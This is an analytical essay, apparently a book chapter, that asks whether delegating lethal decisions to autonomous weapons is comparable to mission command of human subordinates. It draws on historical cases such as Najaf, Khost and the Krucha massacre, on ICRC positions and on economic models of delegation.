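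Paul Scharre, one of the snipers, later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None*, he argues that killing the girl would have been legal but wrong. The laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, and she was scouting for the enemy. When the team discussed what to do differently next time, nobody suggested shooting a child. In a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre says they considered catching a civilian who came near and searching them for a radio. The search would have shown whether the enemy already knew the team's position, or whether the team had perhaps a couple of hours before the person could get back to the village and report it.

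Scharre's legal claim is plausible under the broad American view of direct participation, but less certain than he suggests. The team suspected the girl while she circled them but understood the chirping only afterwards, and the legality of a shot depends on what the soldier knew when he fired. Rules like those on the 2007 Iraq card would have made the shot even harder to justify, because she neither used force nor threatened it. Killing her would also have done little for the mission, because the farmer had already seen the team, so a sniper thinking only about the patrol's purpose had enough reason to hold fire.

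The story is still good evidence of how soldiers use discretion. The team's restraint led to a gunfight and the loss of its position, and its members apparently felt no need to debate the choice. Their commander would hardly have thought to put such restraint in an order. It was part of the implicit intent that Pigeau and McCann describe.

### Kneeling in Najaf

In early April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Hughes led soldiers of the 2nd Battalion, 327th Infantry, into the Iraqi city of Najaf to meet a Shia cleric. The cleric had invited him but apparently had not warned the townspeople, according to The State Press' *People of Najaf rise up against Saddam, support coalition* (2003). Their route led towards the Mosque of Ali, one of the holiest sites in Shia Islam. Some 200 people blocked the street, and agitators spread the story that the Americans had come to seize the mosque. The danger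 to the soldiers was real, since a sniper had fired on an American convoy in the city on two successive days.

Hughes told his men to smile, stop pointing their weapons at the crowd and kneel. When the mood eased, he ordered them to withdraw. CBS News' *A Calm Colonel's Strategic Victory* dates the scene to 3 April. Interviewed for it three years later, Hughes said that a single shot in the air would have led to "some sort of massacre", and that damage to the mosque could have turned every Shia in the country against the coalition and perhaps drawn in Syria or Iran. Nobody can test that last claim. His success may also have made his reasons seem clearer in hindsight, but cameras recorded the orders themselves.

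The law already forbade Hughes to fire on unarmed people for shouting at him. His discretion covered how his men held their weapons, whether they pushed on to the meeting, and whether they stayed in the street. He used it to keep them out of a situation in which one of them might hear a bang, see hostile intent and fire in self-defence. He also gave up his task, the meeting, because pursuing it would have damaged the larger purpose of winning over the city. The riflemen had much less freedom that morning. They knelt because a superior who was present told them to, so Najaf illustrates a commander's judgment and his soldiers' discipline, and only partly delegation.

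American forces in the city also held back when they may have had a right to shoot. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Troops Back Off at Shrine* reported that, according to an American spokesman, Iraqi forces had fired on coalition troops from inside the mosque and the coalition had refused to return fire. A holy site can lose its legal protection when fighters shoot from it. The Americans evidently judged that destroying the mosque would do them more harm than the fighters inside could.

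### Khost, where every report agreed

A soldier who means well and knows the rules can still make the wrong decision if he has the facts wrong. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost province, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, the platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that intercepted radio messages showed the enemy tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger suffered a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible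 for it.

Ramos had the authority to approve the attack, and by his account every source supported it. He was in radio contact and had aircraft overhead, so lost communications do not explain the error. The reports may have been less independent than they seemed. Men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to see the enemy in any movement on a smoky ridge, and a second team may confirm a sighting partly because the first reported it. It is a guess that this happened here, but several observers often make the same mistake this way.

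Ramos thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. The error came in the first decision in the table, identifying the target, and the later decisions could not correct it because nobody weighs the harm to friendly soldiers at a place where everyone believes there are only enemies. Ramos could have held fire until he had another look. But with an enemy thought to be closing on his platoon, waiting could also have got people killed, and he had a duty to defend his men.

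### Orders that a soldier must refuse

A subordinate who departs from an order under mission command does so to serve the commander's purpose. The duty to refuse an unlawful order is different, because it applies even when the subordinate fully understands that purpose and the commander is in contact and insists on the order.

American law presumes that an order is lawful, which puts the burden on the soldier who objects. According to Prescott and colleagues, a soldier who receives a doubtful order should ask the superior whether he or she has understood it correctly before carrying it out. If the superior confirms the order and the soldier still thinks it illegal, the soldier should report it to a higher commander or a military lawyer. A soldier who obeys and later faces trial can plead superior orders only if he or she had to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was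 not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. Commanders who give such orders, or who knowingly let their troops carry them out, are also criminally liable.

A soldier can follow these steps only if someone is there to answer. A soldier who has lost contact cannot ask for clarification or reach a lawyer, and has to rely on earlier army training.

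### Krucha, October 1941

Around 7 October 1941, Major Alfred Commichau, who commanded a German infantry battalion in occupied Belarus, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. The historian Waitman Beorn reconstructed what followed from wartime records and post-war testimony. American officers now study the case using material from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Instructor Resources*.

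First Lieutenant Hermann Kuhls, a member of the Nazi Party and the SS, had his company start shooting immediately. First Lieutenant Josef Sibille refused after a sleepless night. He told Commichau that his company would shoot no Jews unless it caught them with partisans. When Commichau asked when he would "be hard for once", Sibille answered that in this case he never would. Commichau gave him three days, and Sibille refused again. Much of this comes from a letter Sibille wrote to a prosecutor in 1953, when he had reason to present himself well. His account is consistent with the only consequence Prescott and colleagues report, that his fellow officers thought him too soft.

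Captain Friedrich Nöll, whose company was stationed in the village of Krucha, at first ignored the order. When it arrived again in writing, he asked for volunteers and got none. He told his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, to carry out the order. The soldiers were indignant, and Zimber replied that orders were orders. He divided them into groups to round people up, guard them and shoot them, and supervised the killing in a wood 200 metres away. The teaching case gives the number of dead as 114, while *A Calculus of Complicity* (Beorn, 2011) gives at least 150.

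A court in Darmstadt convicted Nöll and Zimber in 1956 as accessories to at least 15 killings and sentenced Nöll to three years and Zimber to two. The judges applied the German military code in force in 1941, under which a subordinate who knew that an order aimed at a crime had to refuse it. They held that Nöll should have asked Commichau for clarification and told him that the Jews in his area were old people, women and children who gave no reasonable cause for fear. An American officer today would have to begin in much the same way. The 1941 code required soldiers to refuse such orders, but a decree issued before the invasion had suspended most prosecutions of German soldiers for crimes against Soviet civilians and allowed an officer to decide on the spot whether to shoot a suspect.

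Commichau's order took the form of a mission-type order. He named the result he wanted and, at least in Sibille's case, a deadline, and seems to have left the method to the companies. Zimber used that freedom to organise the shooting. The officers could also draw on an implicit intent. In September their superiors had held a conference at Mogilev on fighting partisans, during which a company searched a village, found no partisans and shot 32 Jews instead. The report sent to every company afterwards did not mention Jews, yet most of its readers understood that it was meant to draw the army into killing them. Sorvillo's (2014) review of Beorn's *Marching into Darkness* describes a company at Szczuczyn whose men regularly organised hunts for Jews and murdered them on their own initiative. Soldiers can use initiative and shared understanding for whatever purpose their army has taught them, including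 a criminal one.

Discretion also let some men stay out of the killing, though its effect depended on their rank. Sibille's refusal kept a whole company from taking part. At Krucha, Private Wilhelm Magel and a sergeant who was a doctor of theology deliberately did not aim, and then asked Zimber to relieve them. Zimber had a local policeman shoot the person they had missed, then sent the two men back to guard duty.

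Refusing to shoot was less dangerous than many Germans claimed after the war. Prescott and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 documented cases in which soldiers, SS men or policemen refused to shoot Jews or Soviet prisoners. In 49 cases nothing happened to the man who refused, and only one led to imprisonment. Cases that ended badly may have left fewer witnesses, so the true risk could have been higher. Explaining a refusal to others seems to have been more dangerous than refusing. In November 1941, First Lieutenant Nikolaus Hornig refused to take part in shooting 780 Soviet prisoners and told his men that the order was illegal. A court convicted him of undermining their fighting spirit but not of disobedience. He continued to receive his pay while held in Buchenwald for the rest of the war.

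Beorn argues that leadership and unit culture did much to determine who took part. An army would have found it hard to pick the right leaders in advance. The battalion chart in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Case Study* lists both Sibille and Nöll as veterans of the First World War. Sibille had been the local leader of a Nazi teachers' group, and Nöll was a teacher who had spent four years in the SA, the party's paramilitary force. Commichau could have learned little from those entries about which of the two would refuse.

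## The argument that delegating to a machine is the same kind of act

Writers who compare an autonomous weapon to a subordinate officer rarely set out their whole argument, but it has four steps:

1. A commander may delegate lethal decisions to a subordinate whom nobody can supervise at the time.
2. What justifies this is a clear purpose, set limits, the subordinate's proven competence, and a commander who answers for the result.
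3. All four can be in place when the subordinate is a machine.
4. So a commander can justify delegating lethal decisions to a machine in the same way.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, because anyone who rejects it must also condemn the captain who keeps fighting at the bridge after the radios fail. There is also a good argument for step 2. The captain's authority is still legitimate when the radios fail, so its legitimacy can't depend on the colonel's power to intervene. It can't depend on certainty about what the captain will do either, since the battalion commanders in Shattuck's experiment often failed to recognise their own intent in their subordinates' choices. That leaves what the colonel arranged beforehand, and a commander can make arrangements for a machine too.

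The conclusion follows only if the four conditions are sufficient. Armies wrote their doctrine for people, so they never had to list the abilities every recruit already has, such as recognizing that a man with his hands up is surrendering. Critics can therefore argue either that a machine fails one of the four conditions or that the list is incomplete.

| Objection | Step it attacks |
|---|---|
| A programmed weapon receives a detailed order, so it has no purpose to work from | 3, on purpose |
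| A machine cannot reinterpret its commander's intent when circumstances change | 3, on purpose and competence |
| Soldiers trust one another but can only rely on a machine | 2, because the list leaves out trust |
| A commander cannot fairly answer for a killing that no person chose | 3, on the commander who answers |
| A human must be able to step in, or at least be on the spot | 2, because the list leaves out human control |

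### Autonomy as a delegated decision

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon on technology, has defined autonomy in two ways. In 2012 it defined autonomy as a capability that lets a system's action be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries, self-governing", as quoted in *At DoD, Building Autonomy into the World of War* (Pellerin, 2016). The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) instead defines autonomy as something that "results from the delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act within set boundaries. Cougaar Software, a technology company, quoted this definition when it welcomed the study.

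The 2012 definition describes a property of the machine, while the 2016 definition describes something a person has done. Because the 2016 definition applies equally well to a captain and a drone, anyone who accepts it has accepted much of the analogy between delegating to a subordinate and delegating to a machine.

A definition can't settle whether delegating to a machine is the same kind of act as delegating to a person. The word "delegate" is loose enough that someone who sets an alarm clock has, in a sense, delegated the decision about when to wake up. "Authorized" is ambiguous too. An army authorises a captain by granting powers that other people must respect, and it authorises a rifle by approving it for issue. The definition leaves open which kind a weapon receives. Directive 3000.09 avoids the difficulty by describing only what the operator no longer has to do.

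The study is more useful on competence. It asks designers to make sure that people or machines can tell whether a deployed system is working "within its envelope of competence", and can act if it isn't. It also lists intermittent communications among the problems that autonomy could ease. When the link is down, no person can make that check, so the weapon's software would have to detect when the weapon was outside that envelope. *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, observes that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth, which is a serious gap in a case for delegating to a weapon that nobody can recall.

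Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argues from history instead. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, he writes that American forces "long ago gave weapons their proxy" to pick out and attack targets. In 1943 they began using a torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. In 1979 the navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that ignored surface ships, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at any it detected. The Pentagon also developed LOCAAS, a small loitering missile that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it because officials feared that it would hit the wrong target, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

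This record is good evidence that commanders can set limits for a machine, but the safety came almost entirely from those limits. CAPTOR was safe because there are no civilians in the deep ocean and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Nobody relied on the mine to understand the purpose of the attack. Work also insists that people can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines, and that the law does not let weapons make legal determinations. His "proxy" is therefore much narrower than a captain's authority. A human makes the lethal judgment at launch and the weapon completes the attack, whereas the captain at the bridge has to judge who may be attacked. Work's defence of autonomous weapons may be sound, but it does not need mission command as a precedent.

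### Advance control directives

A commander who wants to delegate more than this needs a way to convey purpose and limits before losing contact. Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes one in an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. Devitt begins with the limits of human attention. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, some act so rarely that the person watching loses concentration, and some are too numerous for anyone to watch them all. Devitt asks whether a person could take responsibility for the machines' actions by authorising them in advance.

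Advance care directives are a precedent from medicine. Patients have written them since the 1970s to tell doctors what treatment, such as tube feeding, to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. Other people later act on the patient's earlier decision, and the patient may die as a result.

An "advance control directive" would do the same for a machine that is out of contact. The commander would first spend many hours in simulations with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones, so that the commander could think through each decision at a human pace. The signed document would cover:

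- what the machine can do, and in what terrain and weather
- the missions it may carry out and the law that applies
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which of its functions
- what records it must keep for later review

Once out of contact, the machine would compare what its sensors detected with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the actions authorised there.

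Devitt's proposal explains more fully than any other how a commander could set a purpose and limits in advance and still answer for the result. It requires a lot of the commander, because Devitt thinks someone who signs a directive on partial information cannot be fully responsible. Similarly, a patient's directive carries less weight if the patient had only one hurried talk with a doctor. Devitt argues that if some use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should state the justification and open it to scrutiny, but does not argue that any particular weapon deserves a directive.

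Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a large body of research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Illness near the end of life changes quickly, and patients and doctors can't foresee it in enough detail. Devitt warns military planners to take this seriously, but hopes that they could plan adequately for a limited set of functions. Devitt adds that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind. In war this has both advantages and drawbacks, since a commander may badly want a subordinate to reconsider.

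The precedent also has two weaknesses that matter more for weapons. First, patients decide about their own bodies, while the people living near a target have not consented to the directive. Second, doctors and relatives read a patient's directive and work out what the patient would have wanted in situations it does not mention, much as a subordinate does for a commander under Sonnenberger's test. An advance control directive is addressed to the machine, and Devitt expects it to spell out many more options than an order to a person would, because people can interpret their orders. The medical precedent therefore supports advance decisions that a human will be there to interpret, but a weapon whose communications are jammed has no human interpreter.

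### The ground vehicle and the casualty

Hepworth and colleagues borrow Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" but tie it more closely to mission command. In their account, a commander tells a machine its purpose in ordinary speech and lets it choose the method. They illustrate this with a story about an imaginary vehicle.

An explosive drone hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a nearby soldier unconscious and bleeding. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an unmanned ground vehicle. Its software offers three routes to the field hospital: one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one slow and well hidden. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then confirms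 the order in a backbrief.

On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 percent. Then it meets a fallen tree, and a detour would add 7 percent. It tries to send a message but is in a radio dead zone, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

The vehicle seems to meet all four conditions. It has a purpose and limits, it has gone through months of training and certification, and the commander keeps responsibility. When contact fails, it even exceeds a limit to serve the purpose, as the lieutenant did by leaving the bridge standing at 0600. A real machine that did this reliably would come close to disciplined initiative, at least in its behaviour.

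The vehicle never has to decide whether to kill anyone. The soldier could die if the vehicle chooses a bad route, but it does not have to identify an enemy, judge hostile intent, weigh harm to bystanders or hold fire. It has to balance travel time against the risk of detection, both of which it can estimate, for a patient who plainly needs a surgeon. The paper names the intent to harm as the first thing that sets military robotics apart from other kinds. It proposes its concept for autonomous weapons and every other military use of artificial intelligence, but illustrates it with a mission that lacks that intent.

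Suppose the machine is instead an armed drone, hunting tanks inside a box five kilometres wide. The radio is dead and a tank drives out of the box. Software that reasoned as the ambulance did might relax the boundary to achieve the purpose. Seven percent more driving time does little harm, but the ground beyond the boundary may hold a village or a friendly unit. The captain who learned of the ford faced the same temptation and stayed inside the company's area. A weapon would need to distinguish limits that only serve the purpose, like the 5 percent, from limits that bind even when obeying them hinders the purpose. A commander could label every limit in advance, but each limit marked as fixed leaves less room for the initiative the story is meant to show.

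Real examples of commanding machines in this way are still modest. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) describes dozens of AI agents in a Maryland basement that try to buy underpriced computer hardware before scalpers do. They work around the clock within their owner's intent, even when the owner is unreachable. Nichols says the comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable when ordered into a position, so the commander has to own every risk.

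### Bunker's ratings

The US Army has begun to describe robots in the language of mission command. *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* reports that Army engineers want to fit robots into "the intent, trust and understanding cycle", so that soldiers can focus mostly on things other than operating them. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) examined how far that language applies by rating whether a machine could satisfy each of the seven principles in ADP 6-0. He was sceptical from the start, since he regards mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human" use. AUSA, the army association that published the paper, reports that he wanted a full review of how armed robots would fit the doctrine. In 2026 Hepworth and colleagues revised or confirmed six of his ratings and left out competence.

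| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Revised rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

According to Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, Bunker holds that machines can be competent and accept risk because software can calculate both and neither involves emotion. A machine can share an understanding of the logic of a situation but not of its moral side. It can handle intent, orders and initiative only when the problem can be well defined mathematically, and it falls further behind people as the battlefield grows more complex. Bunker rules out trust because it is a feeling that people build through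 shared experience.

Bunker's two clear yeses look too generous. On competence, Nichols cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A colonel who has watched a captain plan a river crossing can assume that the captain can also read a road sign. With a machine, success at a hard task is much weaker evidence that it can do easy ones. Testers therefore have to check each task separately, in the conditions where the machine will perform it. That is possible for a torpedo that listens for submarines, but much harder for a machine subordinate whose job is to deal with surprises.

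Software can estimate a risk, but mission command also requires somebody to accept it, which means deciding that the gain is worth a possible loss. In the casualty story, the vehicle estimated the risk and the commander accepted it. In the monograph *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, expects autonomous weapons to put fewer of an army's own soldiers in danger. The main risks are then harm to the mission, harm to civilians and escalation, and people bear these risks even if a machine "accepts" them.

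The four mixed ratings may now be too strict. When Bunker wrote, the best-known victories of machines over people were in chess, go and poker. Nichols notes that in 2023 the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that took a human expert four minutes, and that the figure has since passed 16 hours. The view that machines can pursue a stated purpose only where mathematics defines the problem is no longer plausible. The software aboard a jammed drone may still be limited in this way, because the drone cannot call on a large model in a distant data centre.

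Hepworth and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports. They cite recent advances in artificial intelligence, but they also base the higher ratings on the casualty story, in which the vehicle shows initiative because they wrote it that way. Their "yes" for shared understanding is also hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere in the chapter that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined a machine's understanding in such teams.

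Michael recommends the principles of mission command as a guide to using lethal autonomous weapons, but is more careful on this point. A weapon far from human oversight would need to be programmed with its orders, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. Michael concedes that some guidance is not "easily programmable" and that people are more likely than machines to grasp it. Step 3 of the argument assumes that engineers will solve this problem.

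### Speed, and the case for human control

*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) predicts that beyond 2030 artificial intelligence will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, because any force that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. Lacey expects the same of a force that keeps them "on the loop", where they only watch and intervene. The prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as people, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest. Officers would still need a deep understanding of war, because their contribution would be the intent they gave before the fighting.

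Lacey's evidence comes from systems that help people find targets. The Pentagon's Maven system made targeting five times faster, and adding Anthropic's model Claude made it another ten times faster. This allowed American forces to carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or over 340 a day. Early in the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system reportedly produced targets so quickly that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on each.

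Those commanders were still in the loop, at least formally, so the figures show how much faster an army can become with people still in the loop, but not that an army without them beats one that has them. The prediction is most plausible where seconds decide the outcome, as in defence against a mass of missiles, and less plausible at a checkpoint or in a siege.

If Lacey's condition were met, step 3 would become much easier to defend, since a machine that equalled people at every cognitive task could work out what to do about the ford. But even if an army would lose without a weapon, it does not follow that the army may use it. The same reasoning would support using a fast machine that had no clear purpose and nobody to answer for it. The law already requires armies to accept some military disadvantage, for example by forbidding them to kill prisoners who slow them down.

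Defenders of meaningful human control would keep that kind of limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt summarises, wants humans to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and switch them off in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its main reason is that users struggle to anticipate and limit what such weapons will do. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, asks that whoever verifies a target and starts an attack have time to deliberate, have suitable training and information, and be accountable for the result.

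The two camps agree on much of what human control requires. Hepworth and colleagues report four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control: well-trained and informed operators, a means of intervening in time, a thoroughly tested and predictable machine, and a framework of accountability. Advocates of command can accept all of these except the means of intervening, which they consider unrealistic when communications are jammed. They can add that nobody demands such a means for a captain who has lost contact.

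The best reply is that the captain is a human being. If the colonel loses contact, the captain at the bridge can still see the refugees and hold fire, but if an operator loses contact with an autonomous weapon, no human is left to make that judgment. Mission command has always moved control from one person to another. On this view, step 2 leaves out the condition that the subordinate be human, which armies had no reason to write down because every subordinate met it.

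Work thinks a general demand for supervision would be impractical. One American bomb, the CBU-105, releases 40 small warheads that each find an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. Armies don't require supervision even for unguided weapons, since nobody can call back a shell, and a strict rule might push commanders towards less accurate weapons. His argument is convincing when a person has just chosen the group of vehicles under attack, but weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, as the Pentagon's doubts about LOCAAS suggest.

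The CAPTOR mine is a difficult case for those who want supervision everywhere, because it could attack with nobody watching and yet posed almost no danger to civilians. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would allow less supervision of a mine on the ocean floor than of a drone over a road that refugees may use.

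## Whether a programmed weapon receives an intent or a detailed order

The argument from mission command holds only if the machine has a purpose to work from. Critics answer that a fixed-rule weapon has no purpose, only limits on area, time and target type. On this view, the commander has issued an extremely detailed order that is unusual only in the delay before the weapon carries it out.

The way these weapons work supports the critics. In *Target profiles*, a paper for the British campaign group Article 36, Moyes (2019) breaks the process into three stages. Sensors collect data on the surroundings, software analyses them, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions are met. All this happens inside an "envelope" of time and space in which no human takes part. The conditions might be the shape, heat and speed of a type of army truck, but they do not include the commander's reason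 for wanting trucks stopped.

Hepworth and colleagues would count such limits as part of the intent, because they think a commander's intent is at its core a set of bounds on what a machine teammate may do. This view has some merit, since Pigeau and McCann also depict intent as a region. But their region contains the acceptable answers to a military problem, so it changes when the problem does. Once the brigade has escaped, destroying a truck on the bridge is no longer an acceptable answer, even if the truck is still inside the box on the colonel's map and the strike would fall within the permitted hours. A weapon programmed only with those limits can't work out the new region, as a captain who knows the purpose could do alone.

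A fixed-rule weapon loosely satisfies the Australian slogan "what not how". A loitering munition that picks its own moment, angle and vehicle has some choice of method. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, caution that autonomy in particular functions does not make a whole system autonomous. The weapon has no freedom over the task itself, so it cannot apply the German test and drop a task that has lost its purpose.

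### Four recipients

Comparing a mine, a homing munition and two soldiers shows more exactly what a fixed-rule weapon receives.

| Recipient | Who settles what to attack, and when | If the purpose lapses first |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Whoever lays it chooses the place and the trigger, and the victim's arrival sets the moment | It explodes anyway |
| Homing munition | A person picks one target and fires | It strikes anyway, but usually little time has passed |
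| Soldier under a detailed order | The commander, in advance, though the soldier must still refuse an unlawful attack | The soldier may carry on, not knowing the purpose |
| Soldier under a mission-type order | The soldier, within the rules of engagement | The soldier should drop the task and serve the purpose another way |

A homing missile is usually more sophisticated than a mine, but it leaves less undecided because a person has chosen the specific target and when to strike it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" but does not count a munition that merely locks on to a pre-defined target as autonomous, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. By that standard,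 a loitering munition with a target profile is autonomous, as a mine is, though it can move and is far more selective.

The ICRC also holds that each strike by such a weapon is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Lawyers disagree about this, and the ICRC is campaigning for a treaty to restrict these weapons. But its view fits the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. If the attack begins at activation, the weapon completes an attack the commander has already started, with no subordinate's decision in between.

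If anything, the critics' comparison with a detailed order overstates what the weapon can do. A soldier ordered to fire on every truck that reaches a bridge still applies what the army has taught about prisoners, children and ambulances, so the commander can leave most exceptions out of the order. A fixed-rule weapon has only its programmed rules, so the commander must write in every exception or use the weapon only where the exceptions cannot arise.

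### The bridge order as a program

Suppose the colonel has no company to spare and covers the bridge with a batch of loitering munitions that take turns circling overhead. The colonel programs them to attack army trucks and armoured vehicles within a kilometre of the bridge, between 0200 and 0600. Jamming cuts the link soon after 0200. The same three events that surprised the captain then occur.

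In the first case, the brigade gets away by 0400, but the munitions keep circling. When a lone enemy army truck crosses at 0500, one of them destroys it and kills the people inside. The strike does nothing for the brigade, and the captain would have let the truck pass. The strike is probably lawful, though. The ICRC points out that an object stops being a military objective once destroying it offers no definite military advantage, but destroying an enemy army truck nearly always offers some. The weapon's one advantage here is that if enemy tanks attack at 0430, the colonel loses only munitions, not soldiers.

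In the second case, several hundred refugees come onto the bridge at 0300 with army trucks among them. The trucks match the profile, so the munitions dive into the crowd. The colonel could have added a rule to hold fire when people are close to a target, but then the trucks would have driven through to the brigade's road. The captain's barricade was better than striking or holding fire, but a munition can only circle or strike.

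The law would probably have stopped the colonel earlier. The ICRC says that users must judge, when they activate the weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The colonel knew that civilians might be using the bridge and had warned the captain about them. With that warning, the colonel could lawfully give the order to a captain, who could look at the road and decide. If the same task, place and hours were programmed into a weapon with this profile, the attack would probably be unlawful.

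In the third case, the enemy finds the ford three kilometres upstream. Nothing crosses the bridge, so the munitions attack nothing and shut down at 0600. They have followed their instructions, but enemy tanks have reached the brigade. The captain could at least warn the neighbouring unit and block the track, which the munitions cannot do. A bigger box would have covered the ford, but it would also have put any friendly troops or villagers there at risk.

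The colonel could have written more rules, such as having a beacon on the brigade's last vehicle tell the munitions to stop. That rule would have dealt with the early departure, but it is easy to think of in hindsight. Economists call a contract incomplete when the parties cannot write down every contingency in advance. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in management, restates the consequence that the outcome depends on who holds the remaining rights of control and adapts afterwards. A captain at the bridge with a company adapts, but munitions without a radio link keep running the program as written because nobody can change it.

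The advance control directive that Devitt proposes would make the order much longer and better considered, with a great many branches. It would still be a detailed order, because the machine would execute "pre-determined" means, sequences and orders.

### When delegation is worth its cost

None of this shows that a commander should always prefer a soldier. Soldiers get tired, misread the ground and have aims of their own, including staying alive. Economists have developed a theory of such choices for firms. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the basic trade-off as between a loss of control and a loss of information. The person on the spot knows more than the superior but may want something different. Delegating makes sense when the benefit of that local knowledge outweighs the harm from the difference in aims.

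*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) sets out the standard model, which puts this in numerical terms. The right decision is a number θ between 0 and 1 that only the subordinate can observe. If the decision is y, the superior loses (y − θ)², so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The subordinate would like y to equal θ + b, where b is a constant bias, so the superior loses b² by delegating. If the superior instead fixes y in advance and every value of θ is equally likely, the best choice is 1/2, and the average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. Delegation is therefore better as long as b is below about 0.29. When the superior knows very little about what the subordinate will find, delegating even to a fairly biased subordinate works better than giving a fixed order.

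Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation with an arrangement in which the subordinate reports and the superior decides. A subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's distorts the report, so information is lost. Dessein found that the superior should delegate unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. A commander whose radio is jammed cannot receive a report, so the choice is between delegating the decision and fixing it beforehand.

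In this model, the only surprise is about which action is right. Under mission command, a subordinate must also deal with discovering that the task no longer serves its purpose. The following illustration adds this second kind of surprise, using invented numbers.

Consider a model that assigns a loss to each way of deciding the local details of an attack, such as where and when to strike. A fixed order, like a barrage fired by the clock, has a loss of 0.083. A soldier adapts to the details but has a loss of 0.02 from bias and error. A weapon with fast sensors and no fear has a loss of only 0.005. Now suppose that the purpose lapses before the attack with probability p, and that attacking anyway carries a loss of 1. The soldier notices the lapse 80 percent of the time, but neither the barrage nor the weapon ever detects it.

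| | Expected loss | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.083 + p | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Soldier | 0.02 + 0.2p | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Weapon | 0.005 + p | 0.015 | 0.055 |

The weapon does better than the fixed order at any value of p because it adjusts to what its sensors detect. To that extent, the critics are wrong to call it just a delayed order. But p reduces the weapon's performance as much as it reduces the fixed order's. The weapon does better than the soldier only when 0.8p is less than 0.015, or when p is below about 0.019.

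The choice between the weapon and the soldier then depends heavily on how long the mission lasts. If the purpose has a 1 percent chance of lapsing in each hour, the weapon is the better choice for missions of up to about 1 hour 50 minutes. In a faster battle, with a 10 percent chance per hour, that limit falls to about 11 minutes. Shooting down a missile that arrives in 80 seconds takes far less time than either limit. A drone that hunts along a road for a whole day exceeds both, and even at 1 percent per hour its expected loss is about 0.22, compared with 0.06 for the soldier.

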